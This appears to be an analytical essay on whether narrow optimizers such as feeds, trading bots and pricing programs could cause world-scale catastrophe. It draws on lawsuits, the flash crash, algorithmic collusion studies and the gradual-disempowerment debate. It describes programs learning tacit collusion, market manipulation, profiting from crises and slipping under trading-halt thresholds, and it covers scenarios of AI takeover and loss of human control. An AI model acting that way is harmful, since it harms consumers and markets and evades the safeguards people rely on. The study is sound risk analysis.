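American courts now treat feeds mainly as a danger to children. In the first case to reach a verdict, a Los Angeles jury in early 2026 ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman for designing addictive platforms. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta has appealed. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in March, and in August the judge ordered it to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against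 Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Meta said it would appeal that decision too. The New Mexico case also concerned the sexual exploitation of children, so the sums don't measure the harm from the feed alone.

The largest case ended in August 2026 with a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay dozens of states up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), teenagers will generally be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They will also be able to choose a chronological feed. The settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts as long as the user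 keeps scrolling.

A time limit reduces the number of choices the feed makes for each teenager, but it doesn't change the feed's options or score. The chronological option may do little for teenagers who already follow accounts the algorithm recommended, if they behave like the adults in the X experiment. About $5 billion of Meta's payment, and stricter limits on teenagers' use, depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. This fits Christiano's point that nobody wants to be the only one to slow down, but here the states have used that reluctance to give the whole industry a reason to move together.

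Over 3,000 other cases remain in a joint proceeding in California and over 3,000 more in federal court, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026). Judges chose a few as test cases, but the companies have settled most of those before a verdict, including one with two teenagers in the fall of 2026. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defenses, because it's hard to show that a specific feature harmed a particular person, but that they don't want to risk a massive verdict. The settlements are therefore weak evidence about what feeds do to people. The next federal trial of a school district's claims is due in January 2027, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026).

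California has gone further than the settlement with a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that bars platforms from giving children under 16 features such as personalized feeds. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to block it. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. If the law survives, researchers could compare California's teenagers with those in other states. Unlike the earlier experiments, this comparison would include teenagers' influence on one another, since whole schools would lose their personalized feeds at once. It would probably still miss any change in what people post, because most people who post would still be writing for the rest of the world.

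## Evidence from trading and pricing algorithms

A trading program can only place orders, and a gas station's pricing program sets one price at a time. Such programs leave better evidence than social media feeds do. Exchanges record orders to the millisecond, and Germany requires gas stations to disclose their prices, while researchers have to survey people to find out how a feed affected their politics.

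Trading and pricing algorithms can do harm through a *software fault*, which makes a program do something its owner never wanted. They can also do harm through a *chain reaction*, in which each program works as intended but their actions trigger one another, or through *proxy divergence*, in which a program raises its score but leaves people worse off. These are easy to confuse, but only proxy divergence should get worse as optimizers get better.

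### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock indexes fell 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, though no news explained the fall. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

The trigger was a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 stock index, for about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale, the company, Waddell & Reed, had used both human traders and programs, and the first 75,000 contracts took over five hours to sell. This time it used one program, whose only rule was to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program finished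 in about 20 minutes.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:30 | After a day of bad news from Europe, buy orders total $2.65 billion, down from nearly $6 billion in the morning |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them; the price falls 3% |
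| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders are below 1% of their morning level; the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |

The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders typically hold no more than three or four thousand contracts between them, so they soon sold what they had bought, often to one another. This raised trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

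A simple model shows how such a loop can get out of control. Suppose other traders would trade B contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in total. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, in the next minute it sells

s' = 0.09 × (B + k × s).

If B is 20,000 and k is 5, the program's sales level off at about 3,300 a minute. But if k is above 1/0.09, or about 11, its sales grow without limit. The same program can therefore be harmless one day and cause runaway selling on another, depending on how often other traders resell the contracts.

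The program used trading volume to estimate how much selling the market could absorb. The regulators' staffs point out that volume is an unreliable guide to this when prices are moving sharply. But the flash crash was mainly a chain reaction. It wasn't a full case of proxy divergence, because the program followed a fixed rule and didn't choose its sales to raise the volume.

*The Flash Crash*, a later study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, supports this reading. They examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. All the short-term intermediaries combined never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. So the crash didn't require any of these programs to malfunction or behave unusually.

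Fast selling seems to have made the 2010 fall worse. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the price declines in five crashes with those that a general model of markets predicts from the amounts sold. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, while the 1929 crash was smaller, which they suggest is partly because people sold more slowly in 1929. Limiting how fast a program can sell might therefore reduce the harm even if it still sells the same amount.

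#### Whether a small trader could have caused it

In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he didn't intend to carry out. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) considers it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because orders that far from the current price have little or no relationship to later price movements. The paper finds the official explanation consistent with the data, and its simulation produces similar crashes when a large sale hits a market in poor condition.

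They can't rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders, and they note that any of millions of actions that day might have triggered the crash. If so, the size of an action is a poor guide to its effects when a market is already close to collapse. But an optimizer would cause such crashes only by accident unless it gained from them or kept pushing the market toward collapse.

#### How the fall ended

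The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, has an automatic safeguard against cascades of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In 2010, the safeguard paused trading if such a cascade would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly 0.6%. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders can still place, change or cancel orders during a pause, but no trades take place. The exchange then finds a new starting price by auction.

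After the pause, the fund's program sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in under six minutes. It was selling more than twice as fast as before, yet prices rose because buyers had returned. So the number of contracts for sale by itself can't explain the crash.

The pause may not have been the only reason that buyers returned. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large stock index fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterward. The researchers tentatively suggest that traders may have returned partly because they could now tell which prices were out of date.

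The pause also didn't protect individual stocks. As the E-mini started to recover, many of the programs that normally trade those stocks had shut down, because their owners had set them to stop after extreme price movements. With hardly any buyers left, some sell orders matched placeholder bids of one cent. Shares of the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m.

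A pause by the whole market gives buyers time to return, but if individual firms pause while others keep selling, the price can fall further. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that trading between markets broke down in a similar way during the crash. Traders normally keep prices in line across markets by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in a single market.

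### Knight Capital's faulty program

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost over $460 million, according to the SEC (2013). The loss nearly bankrupted the firm (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

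Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old function that couldn't detect when an order was complete, so the program kept sending orders. The case is weak evidence about proxy failure because the program wasn't maximizing a flawed score, and a smarter optimizer with the same task would have done less damage.

The Knight incident shows that a program that only places orders can do about $10 million of harm a minute. It also shows that people can miss a warning. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

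### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

The gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for is easier to see in programs that set prices. Profit is a reasonable proxy for serving customers when companies compete, because a company that charges too much loses business. If competing programs learn to keep their prices high, profits rise but customers are worse off.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn this without instructions to collude. In their main simulation, two firms sell similar products, and each firm's program repeatedly chooses one of 15 prices. The program remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It uses Q-learning, with a table of the estimated value, Q, of charging each price in each situation. After each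 round, it updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ, which is 0.95 in the main simulation, sets how much future profit counts. The programs start by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to those with the highest estimated values. They can't communicate and have no prior information about the market.

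If a product costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47, and the monopoly price is a little over $1.90. The programs' *profit gain*, which is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level, was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings.

The programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts. After both programs had finished learning, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round. The other responded with its own cut, and a short price war followed before both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually after five to seven rounds. In over 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more from the price war than it gained from the cut.

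A simplified example shows why punishment works. Suppose each firm earns $10 a day at the high price and $6 a day during a price war. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $13 on the first day, then $6 a day during a five-day price war. Its total over the six days is $13 + 5 × $6 = $43, instead of the $60 it would have earned by keeping the high price. A program that maximizes only today's profit would still cut the price, because $13 is more than $10.

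The simulations show the same dependence on future profits.

| Simulation | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms that give future profits little weight (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last figure is close to competition, since the programs could reach about 12% just by choosing the nearest available price above the competitive one. Gains were also small when the programs had no memory and so couldn't punish a rival. The programs therefore keep their prices high because of the effect on their rival's later prices, which means each can steer another optimizer with just 15 options.

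In a typical version of the simulation, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle. That would take over 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about a year and seven months at one a minute. The programs started to raise prices much earlier, but real markets also change while programs are learning. The simulation shows that programs can learn to collude without being instructed to, but it doesn't show that companies' pricing programs have done so.

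### Gas stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to the stations' margins (the price they charge for fuel minus what they pay for it) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), give the main figures in an article with the same title.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers inferred which ones did from their pricing behavior. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to competitors, crude oil prices and the weather. If at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks, they counted the station as using the software. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

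Stations that adopt new software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign of whether its headquarters was encouraging adoption. They then estimated the effect of adoption that came from this encouragement rather than from a station's own circumstances.

Adopting the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but only for stations with competitors nearby. This suggests the software weakened competition, since a station with no competitors would also gain from better predictions of what drivers will pay. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. If the margin was 8 cents a liter, a 40% increase would add 3.2 cents, or about €32 a year for someone who buys 1,000 liters.

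The stations also behaved similarly to Calvano and colleagues' programs. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. If competitors match every cut immediately, a station gains very few customers by cutting its price.

This is the best real-world evidence of proxy divergence from a program whose only action is to set a price. It is indirect because the researchers couldn't see the programs. They don't know whether competing stations bought the same software, which could coordinate prices by collecting data from all of them, or whether separate programs learned to avoid competition. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies involved.

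This problem is harder to correct than Knight's because the software is earning the station owner the profits it was supposed to earn, whereas Knight's owners had every reason to stop their program. But the harm is limited, because a station that charges more than the monopoly price loses so many customers that its profits fall. A program that perfectly maximized profit would stop raising prices at that point. Many such overcharges could add up to billions of dollars, but making the programs smarter wouldn't push prices much above the monopoly level.

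### AI traders that hold back

Programs that trade on private information can also earn more by competing less. Suppose two traders know that an asset selling for $100 is worth $110, and every unit they buy raises the price by 40 cents. If each buys eight units, the price rises to $106.40 and each earns 8 × $3.60 = $28.80. If each buys only six, the price rises to $104.80 and each earns 6 × $5.20 = $31.20. Both earn more by holding back, though either could earn even more by buying nine units while the other buys six. Holding back also leaves the price further from the asset's true value, which makes the price less useful to everyone else.

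In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated markets in which programs face this kind of choice. Using Q-learning, the programs earned profits above the competitive level in a wide range of markets. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms that produce these profits under different conditions.

The first, which the paper calls "artificial intelligence", is similar to a price war. If few people trade at random, the last price shows whether the programs traded aggressively. The programs learn to hold back after a small price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. A program that trades aggressively to take more than its share moves the price, which makes the others trade aggressively too.

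The other mechanism, "artificial stupidity", works even when random trading makes prices too noisy for the first. A program may try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck and set its estimate of such trades too low. It then stops making them, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the program keeps making aggressive trades until the results bring the estimate closer to the truth. The errors that last therefore tend to make the programs too cautious.

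Better learning should reduce collusion that arises because programs underestimate the profit from aggressive trades, since continued testing will correct the error. It doesn't reduce collusion enforced by punishment, because the punishment makes cheating unprofitable. High profits alone therefore don't show whether more capable traders would make the problem better or worse.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because the researchers themselves say the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. This matters legally, because competition authorities usually look for communication between companies. But the other traders in the simulation lose the benefits of competition either way.

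#### From holding back to manipulation

In an earlier summary of the research, Dou wrote that AI traders could profit by "strategically manipulating low order flows". This is mild manipulation, in which the programs move prices less than their information justifies. Spoofing and other deliberate attempts to mislead the market are more worrying because they can push an asset's price away from its true value.

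A program could discover a more harmful strategy using only ordinary orders. Suppose it buys 100 shares, which pushes the price steadily from $100 to $101. Other programs treat the rise as a sign of good news and buy too, pushing the price to $103. The first program then sells its shares, which pushes the price steadily down to $102. It paid an average of $100.50 per share and received an average of $102.50, for a total profit of $200. If no other program had followed its purchase, its sale would have pushed the price back to $100 and it would have made nothing.

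The strategy works because the program's purchases change what other traders do. A program whose score included the profit from the later sale could learn it by trial and error, without any concept of misleading anyone. But if other traders know what the shares are worth, they will sell when the price rises above that value, and the program will lose money. Manipulation is therefore easiest in markets where many traders follow recent prices and few know what an asset is worth.

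### Profiting from a crisis

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) examines the risks of using AI in finance, including the risk that trading models might learn that periods of market stress help them make money. The news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* describes the fear that such models could trigger or amplify large price movements by exploiting other firms' weaknesses.

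A trading model could increase its expected profit by causing turbulence. As a toy example, suppose it earns $1 million on a calm day and $5 million on a turbulent one, and one day in ten is turbulent. Its expected profit is $1.4 million a day. If it can raise the chance of turbulence to 70% by spending $2 million on extra selling in the morning, its expected profit rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 − 2 = $1.8 million.

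A model scored separately on each trade wouldn't learn this, because the morning's selling loses money. Even a model scored on the whole day would need experience of causing turbulence, and real crises are rare. A firm might train it on simulated crises, but the model would learn only what works in the simulation. The Bank warns of a plausible case of steering by a program that can only trade, but doesn't report that it has happened.

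The incentive also has a limit, because the model profits from turbulence only while it can still trade and the firms on the other side of its trades can pay. It would gain nothing from a collapse that closed the markets permanently, though its estimate of how much stress the markets can take might be wrong.

The Bank has since begun to test for a different danger, "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is using simulations and working with other countries' authorities to understand how AI agents might affect trading. In a letter published in April 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's view that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI.

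Trading programs can herd even if none of them gains from a crisis. Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, more than 20 of them will sell on only about one day in 1,000. If they all use the same model, all 100 will sell on one day in ten. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, so testing the models one at a time wouldn't reveal the danger.

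### Halts, limits and rescues

Trading halts are a deliberate form of damping. Soon after the flash crash, US stock exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in trading for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved more than 10% in five minutes. In testimony about the crash, the SEC said the pause would give the market time to attract buyers and find a reasonable price.

Trading halts work best when prices have fallen for no good reason. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth about as much at 3:00 p.m. on the day of the flash crash as at 2:40, so buyers had a reason to come back. If a fall in prices had already bankrupted a bank or made a utility cancel a new power plant, a five-minute pause wouldn't undo the damage.

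A program might also learn to avoid triggering a halt. If a stock fell by 9% every five minutes, the proposed rule would never apply, but the stock would lose about two-thirds of its value in an hour. The flash crash doesn't test this possibility, because the fund's program followed a fixed rule and couldn't adapt to the safeguard.

Limits on how much a trader can buy or sell can reduce that trader's losses, but they can also make a chain reaction worse. Knight might have lost far less if it had linked the account that received the shares to an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure, and the SEC criticized it for not doing so. In the flash crash, high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, which protected them from large losses but meant that they had to sell what they had just bought. A limit on each trader also wouldn't prevent herding, because 100 funds that stay within their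 limits can still sell at the same time.

A central bank can help when ordinary buyers run out of money or refuse to take more risk. In September 2022, falling prices of British government bonds forced pension funds to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying about £19 billion of bonds over two and a half weeks. This spiral didn't depend on trading algorithms, and the Bank had days to respond, whereas the E-mini's sharpest fall lasted four and a half minutes.

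Rescues could also change what trading models learn. If a central bank reliably buys after a steep fall, a model can profit by buying just before the rescue, and it would profit more if it could help cause the fall. Regulators have no experience with programs that learn from past interventions to exploit rescues in this way. Tests of such programs would have to simulate the central bank's likely response.

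None of these measures would lower the price of gasoline at a German station, because margins there rose gradually and not through a large trade. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish competitors for cutting prices. Such a test could work like Calvano and colleagues' experiment, in which a forced price cut led to punishment in the next round.

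## What separates large-scale harm from a world-scale catastrophe

Scam ads, overpriced gasoline and market crashes can cost people billions of dollars, but the world keeps functioning afterward. For a narrow optimizer to cause a world-scale catastrophe, its harm would have to reach so much of the world that no part was left healthy enough to help the rest recover. People would also have to permanently fail to stop it.

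It is hard for a harm to last forever, because people get many chances to fix it. If they have a 10% chance of fixing it each year, the chance that it lasts 50 years is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. But if the harm also makes people worse at fixing it, so that the yearly chance halves every decade, there is about a 13% chance that nobody ever fixes it. A slow harm can become permanent only if something keeps reducing people's ability to respond, and much of the disagreement is about whether anything would.

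### Whether people would correct the harm

Ngo also had more general reasons to expect a correction. People usually stop using technology in ways that turn out to be bad for humanity. He admitted that there are many exceptions, but he expected unprecedented support for preventing a slow catastrophe because it would do more harm than anything before it. Governments can punish even the biggest companies once voters turn against those companies, and they already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller risks. Narrow AI should also bring large benefits. Better search, translation and research tools would help people steer society, and a rich society is under less pressure to hand power to systems it distrusts.

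Facebook's record gives this view some support, since the company eventually stopped rewarding the "angry" emoji. But a correction may not last. Scam ads from China returned soon after Meta disbanded the team that was removing them.

Christiano replied that change is speeding up. He thought the world might not invest heavily in the problem until five to ten years before a "singularity", a period of explosive growth driven by AI. A society that needs 20 years to regulate a harmful product would then be too late. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that aviation, nuclear energy and finance all learned to manage their hazards, but that institutions can fall behind even while they improve.

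Christiano's other reply was that people can benefit enormously from AI and still lose influence relative to it. Suppose people start with 99 units of influence over the future and automated systems start with one. If people's influence grows by 2% a year and the systems' by 25%, after 25 years people have 64% more influence than they started with, but their share has fallen from 99% to 38%. Ngo objected that someone could have made the same complaint about machines' physical strength centuries ago. Christiano answered that physical strength is equally useful for any long-term goal, while automated reasoning may be more useful for measurable goals than for other goals.

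The argument about pace applies to narrow optimizers, since a company can install pricing programs faster than a legislature can study them. The argument about influence mostly doesn't apply to them, because Christiano was describing systems that reason about the future.

The two also disagreed about whether people would notice a problem. Ngo distinguished the easy-to-collect measurements that train a system from the harder ones that people can use to check it later. For example, a feed trains on clicks, but its owner can survey users a year later. Because the feed never trained on the survey, training gave it no incentive to manipulate the results. Christiano expected this protection to be weaker, because developers will look for training methods that also do well on the harder checks. If a company keeps whichever version of its feed gets the best survey results, it is optimizing the feed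 for the survey too.

### Whether millions of optimizers cancel out

Christiano's story ends with millions of optimizers that together resist reform, but Ngo saw no good reason to think the optimizers would push in one direction "rather than mostly cancelling each other out".

Suppose a million programs each push household debt up or down by one unit. If they choose directions independently, the typical total is √1,000,000 = 1,000 units, only 0.1% of what they could do by all pushing the same way. Ngo is right about this case. But if the pushes of any two programs have a correlation of ρ, the typical total for N programs is

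√(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.01, this comes to about 100,000 units, 100 times as much. Someone comparing any two of the programs would hardly notice a correlation that small.

Programs that share a proxy can push in the same direction for a more direct reason, which is that they can all raise part of their scores together at the public's expense. Two gas stations compete for each other's customers, and these efforts largely cancel out, but both earn more when prices are high. In Germany, margins rose most where every station had adopted pricing software. The argument that programs' efforts cancel out holds just for the part of a score that one program can raise only by lowering another's.

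A shared supplier or shared training data can also make programs behave alike, because they will make the same mistakes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, mentions corrupted data that spreads through shared training pipelines, but doesn't estimate how much sharing there is. Sharing a supplier makes repairs easier, since one update can reach every customer. A shared proxy lacks this advantage, because if one lender stops profiting from late fees, the others still have the same reason to charge them.

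Opposing pushes can do harm even when they cancel out. Two campaigns that buy equally effective attack ads may leave the vote unchanged but make voters angrier. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a more extreme case in which AI systems competing on behalf of rival groups use up resources in conflicts, such as wars, that leave all the groups worse off.

### Four narrow systems in one town

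Imagine a town where separate companies run four programs.

| Program | Options per decision | Score |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | 1,000 articles | Clicks |
| Lender | Approve or refuse a loan | Repayments |
| Shop | 15 prices | Profit |
| Employer | Interview or reject an applicant | New workers who stay a year |

Together the four programs have 1,000 × 2 × 15 × 2 = 60,000 combinations of actions for each resident. A single planner that controlled all four would have a broad action space, because it could perform four different kinds of act. It could punish a critic by hiding her articles, refusing her loans, raising her prices and rejecting her job applications. Separately, each program compares only its own options, not combinations, and there are 1,000 + 2 + 15 + 2 = 1,019 options across all four.

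Unlike *coordinated control* of this sort, *uncoordinated drift* doesn't need a common planner. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a story in which employers use an algorithm to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some rejected applicants can't find work and steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and these arrests raise the algorithm's predicted risk of arrest for similar applicants. Nobody planned this outcome, and no single company is mainly responsible for it.

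Something similar could happen in the town. The employer rejects people with bad credit, and the lender refuses people without jobs. The shop charges more where residents can't afford to travel to a cheaper one. The feed shows worried residents alarming economic news, so they spend less and local businesses hire fewer people. Suppose that half of each problem fades every year by itself, but that each problem also adds a fifth of its size to each of the others. If n programs interact and their problems all start at the same size x, then a year later each has size

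x' = (0.5 + 0.2 × (n − 1)) × x.

| Programs that interact | Size after 1 year, compared with the start | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 70% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 4 | 110% | 259% |

An auditor who tested any one program while the others stayed the same would see its problem fading quickly and approve it. The numbers are invented, but they show that programs that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Regulators could also miss the problem by fixing only one connection. If they banned the employer from using credit records and the lender from using employment records, the problems would still eventually grow by about 1% a year.

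But growth of 10% a year isn't hard to stop. Residents would only have to remove a little over 9% of the problems each year. They could also switch the programs off, which none of the programs can prevent.

The four programs have a broad combined list of actions, but no single optimizer chooses from the whole list, so whether they amount to one broad action space depends on how the term is defined. A catastrophe caused by drift would therefore only weaken the claim that catastrophe requires a broad action space. It would still show that keeping each system narrow isn't enough to keep people safe.

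Researchers usually describe gradual loss of control as drift. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single defining event. In another story, Critch and Russell describe drift that ends in extinction through a "production web" of automated companies. The companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. They have no common planner, but their software isn't narrow, because it can manage whole companies and do engineering work.

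### Accounts of gradual catastrophe

#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, while one funded by oil revenue can ignore them. If AI takes over most work, governments and companies will need people less, and voting, striking and boycotting will become much less effective.

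The effects can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, which makes it easier to replace more of them. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Even if no AI system seeks power, people could stay rich but have little say in what happens or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford food or land while the economy keeps growing.

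This account gives little support to the idea that narrow optimizers are enough to cause a world-scale catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier machines that automated narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, and left people with other work to do. Their argument depends on AI that can replace people at nearly everything. A very large collection of narrow programs might do that, but only if it could also design, supervise and repair the programs.

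The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies and other assets. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The post therefore argues that a few people gaining extreme power is much more likely than everyone losing power. It also argues that people would have time to understand and respond to a gradual problem.

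This objection assumes that the owners want to hear the truth. The post itself describes a world where people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. Rule by a small elite would also do little to reassure everyone else. Bales counts such rule as an existential catastrophe if it lasts long enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, even though some humans would still be in control.

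*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes things worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process. People organize against technologies that threaten them, as English textile workers did by smashing machines in 1811–1812 and Hollywood writers did by demanding limits on AI in 2023. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

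If some countries kept control, they could help the others regain it, which is a serious problem for any argument that the loss would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries which limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Resistance might not reverse the loss either. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking in the past often had only a short-lived effect, and a violent conflict over AI could leave people less able to repair the damage.

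#### Accumulating risks

Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that builds from many smaller disruptions. Each weakens society a little, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her imagined world of 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs, fake content has destroyed trust, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

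Narrow optimizers play a secondary role in this scenario. They could cause some of the earlier damage, for example through feeds and trading programs, but the attack comes from a network of hijacked devices with some ability to act as agents, and people fight the wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a regional problem can become global. Her reply explains well how harm could spread, but it is weaker on whether the harm would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years even though Covid reached almost everywhere.

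She also considers the objection that nobody can track or predict so many interacting disruptions. She agrees that the complexity is real and says researchers should therefore monitor it and look for warning signs, perhaps using simulations. This is sensible, but until someone finds reliable warning signs, almost any sequence of bad news fits the hypothesis.

#### Interacting crises

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests more specifically that harms might do more damage together than they would separately because some reduce society's ability to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Responding to one emergency uses up resources, as when Covid left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Rich people can buy protection from many harms, so those with the most power may have the least reason to act. False information makes it harder for people to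 agree on what is wrong.

In the town with four programs, suppose that residents normally remove 12% of the problems each year, so the problems shrink by about 3% a year. If unrest and exhaustion cut the share they remove to 5%, the problems grow by about 4.5% a year, even though no program has changed.

Bales sees three ways that such a crisis could end in existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, a society that AI systems run without anyone steering it, and an AI takeover made easier by the disorder. The second relies most on proxies, because he imagines AI systems that promote measures such as GDP at the expense of human well-being. But these systems make a society's central decisions, which gives them a far wider range of actions than choosing ads or setting prices.

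He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to study. He notes that a dramatic accident could lead to better regulation, which would reduce other harms, but he deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly. His paper therefore explains how society's ability to respond might decline, without estimating how likely that decline is.

### Power grids and other vital services

The strongest candidate for a narrow system that could cause a catastrophe on its own is one that runs a service everybody needs. In his 2021 post, Ngo wrote that people might come to depend so heavily on the internet or the electrical grid that its failure would be a global catastrophe, and that it might be efficient to let one AI system manage it. A single bug or virus could then do enormous damage. He considered this a fairly predictable problem that ordinary safeguards would handle, especially since many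 people distrust AI.

A software bug can cause a blackout, and so could proxy divergence. Suppose a program decides how much spare generating capacity to keep ready, and it tries to minimize the cost of electricity plus a penalty for outages. It starts with a reserve of 15% and cuts it by 0.1 percentage points a week. Costs fall every week and nothing goes wrong. After two years the reserve is down to 4.6%. Then a once-a-decade storm knocks out 5% of capacity, which is more than the reserve can replace, and there is a blackout. Each of the program's actions was small, unlike an order to launch nuclear weapons.

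Ngo's reply still applies here. Engineers can watch the reserve shrink, and a rule keeping it at or above 10% would have prevented this blackout. But the rule costs money every week and looks wasteful while the weather is good. Ordinary safeguards deal better with a sudden fault, which everyone notices, than with a safety margin that slowly disappears.

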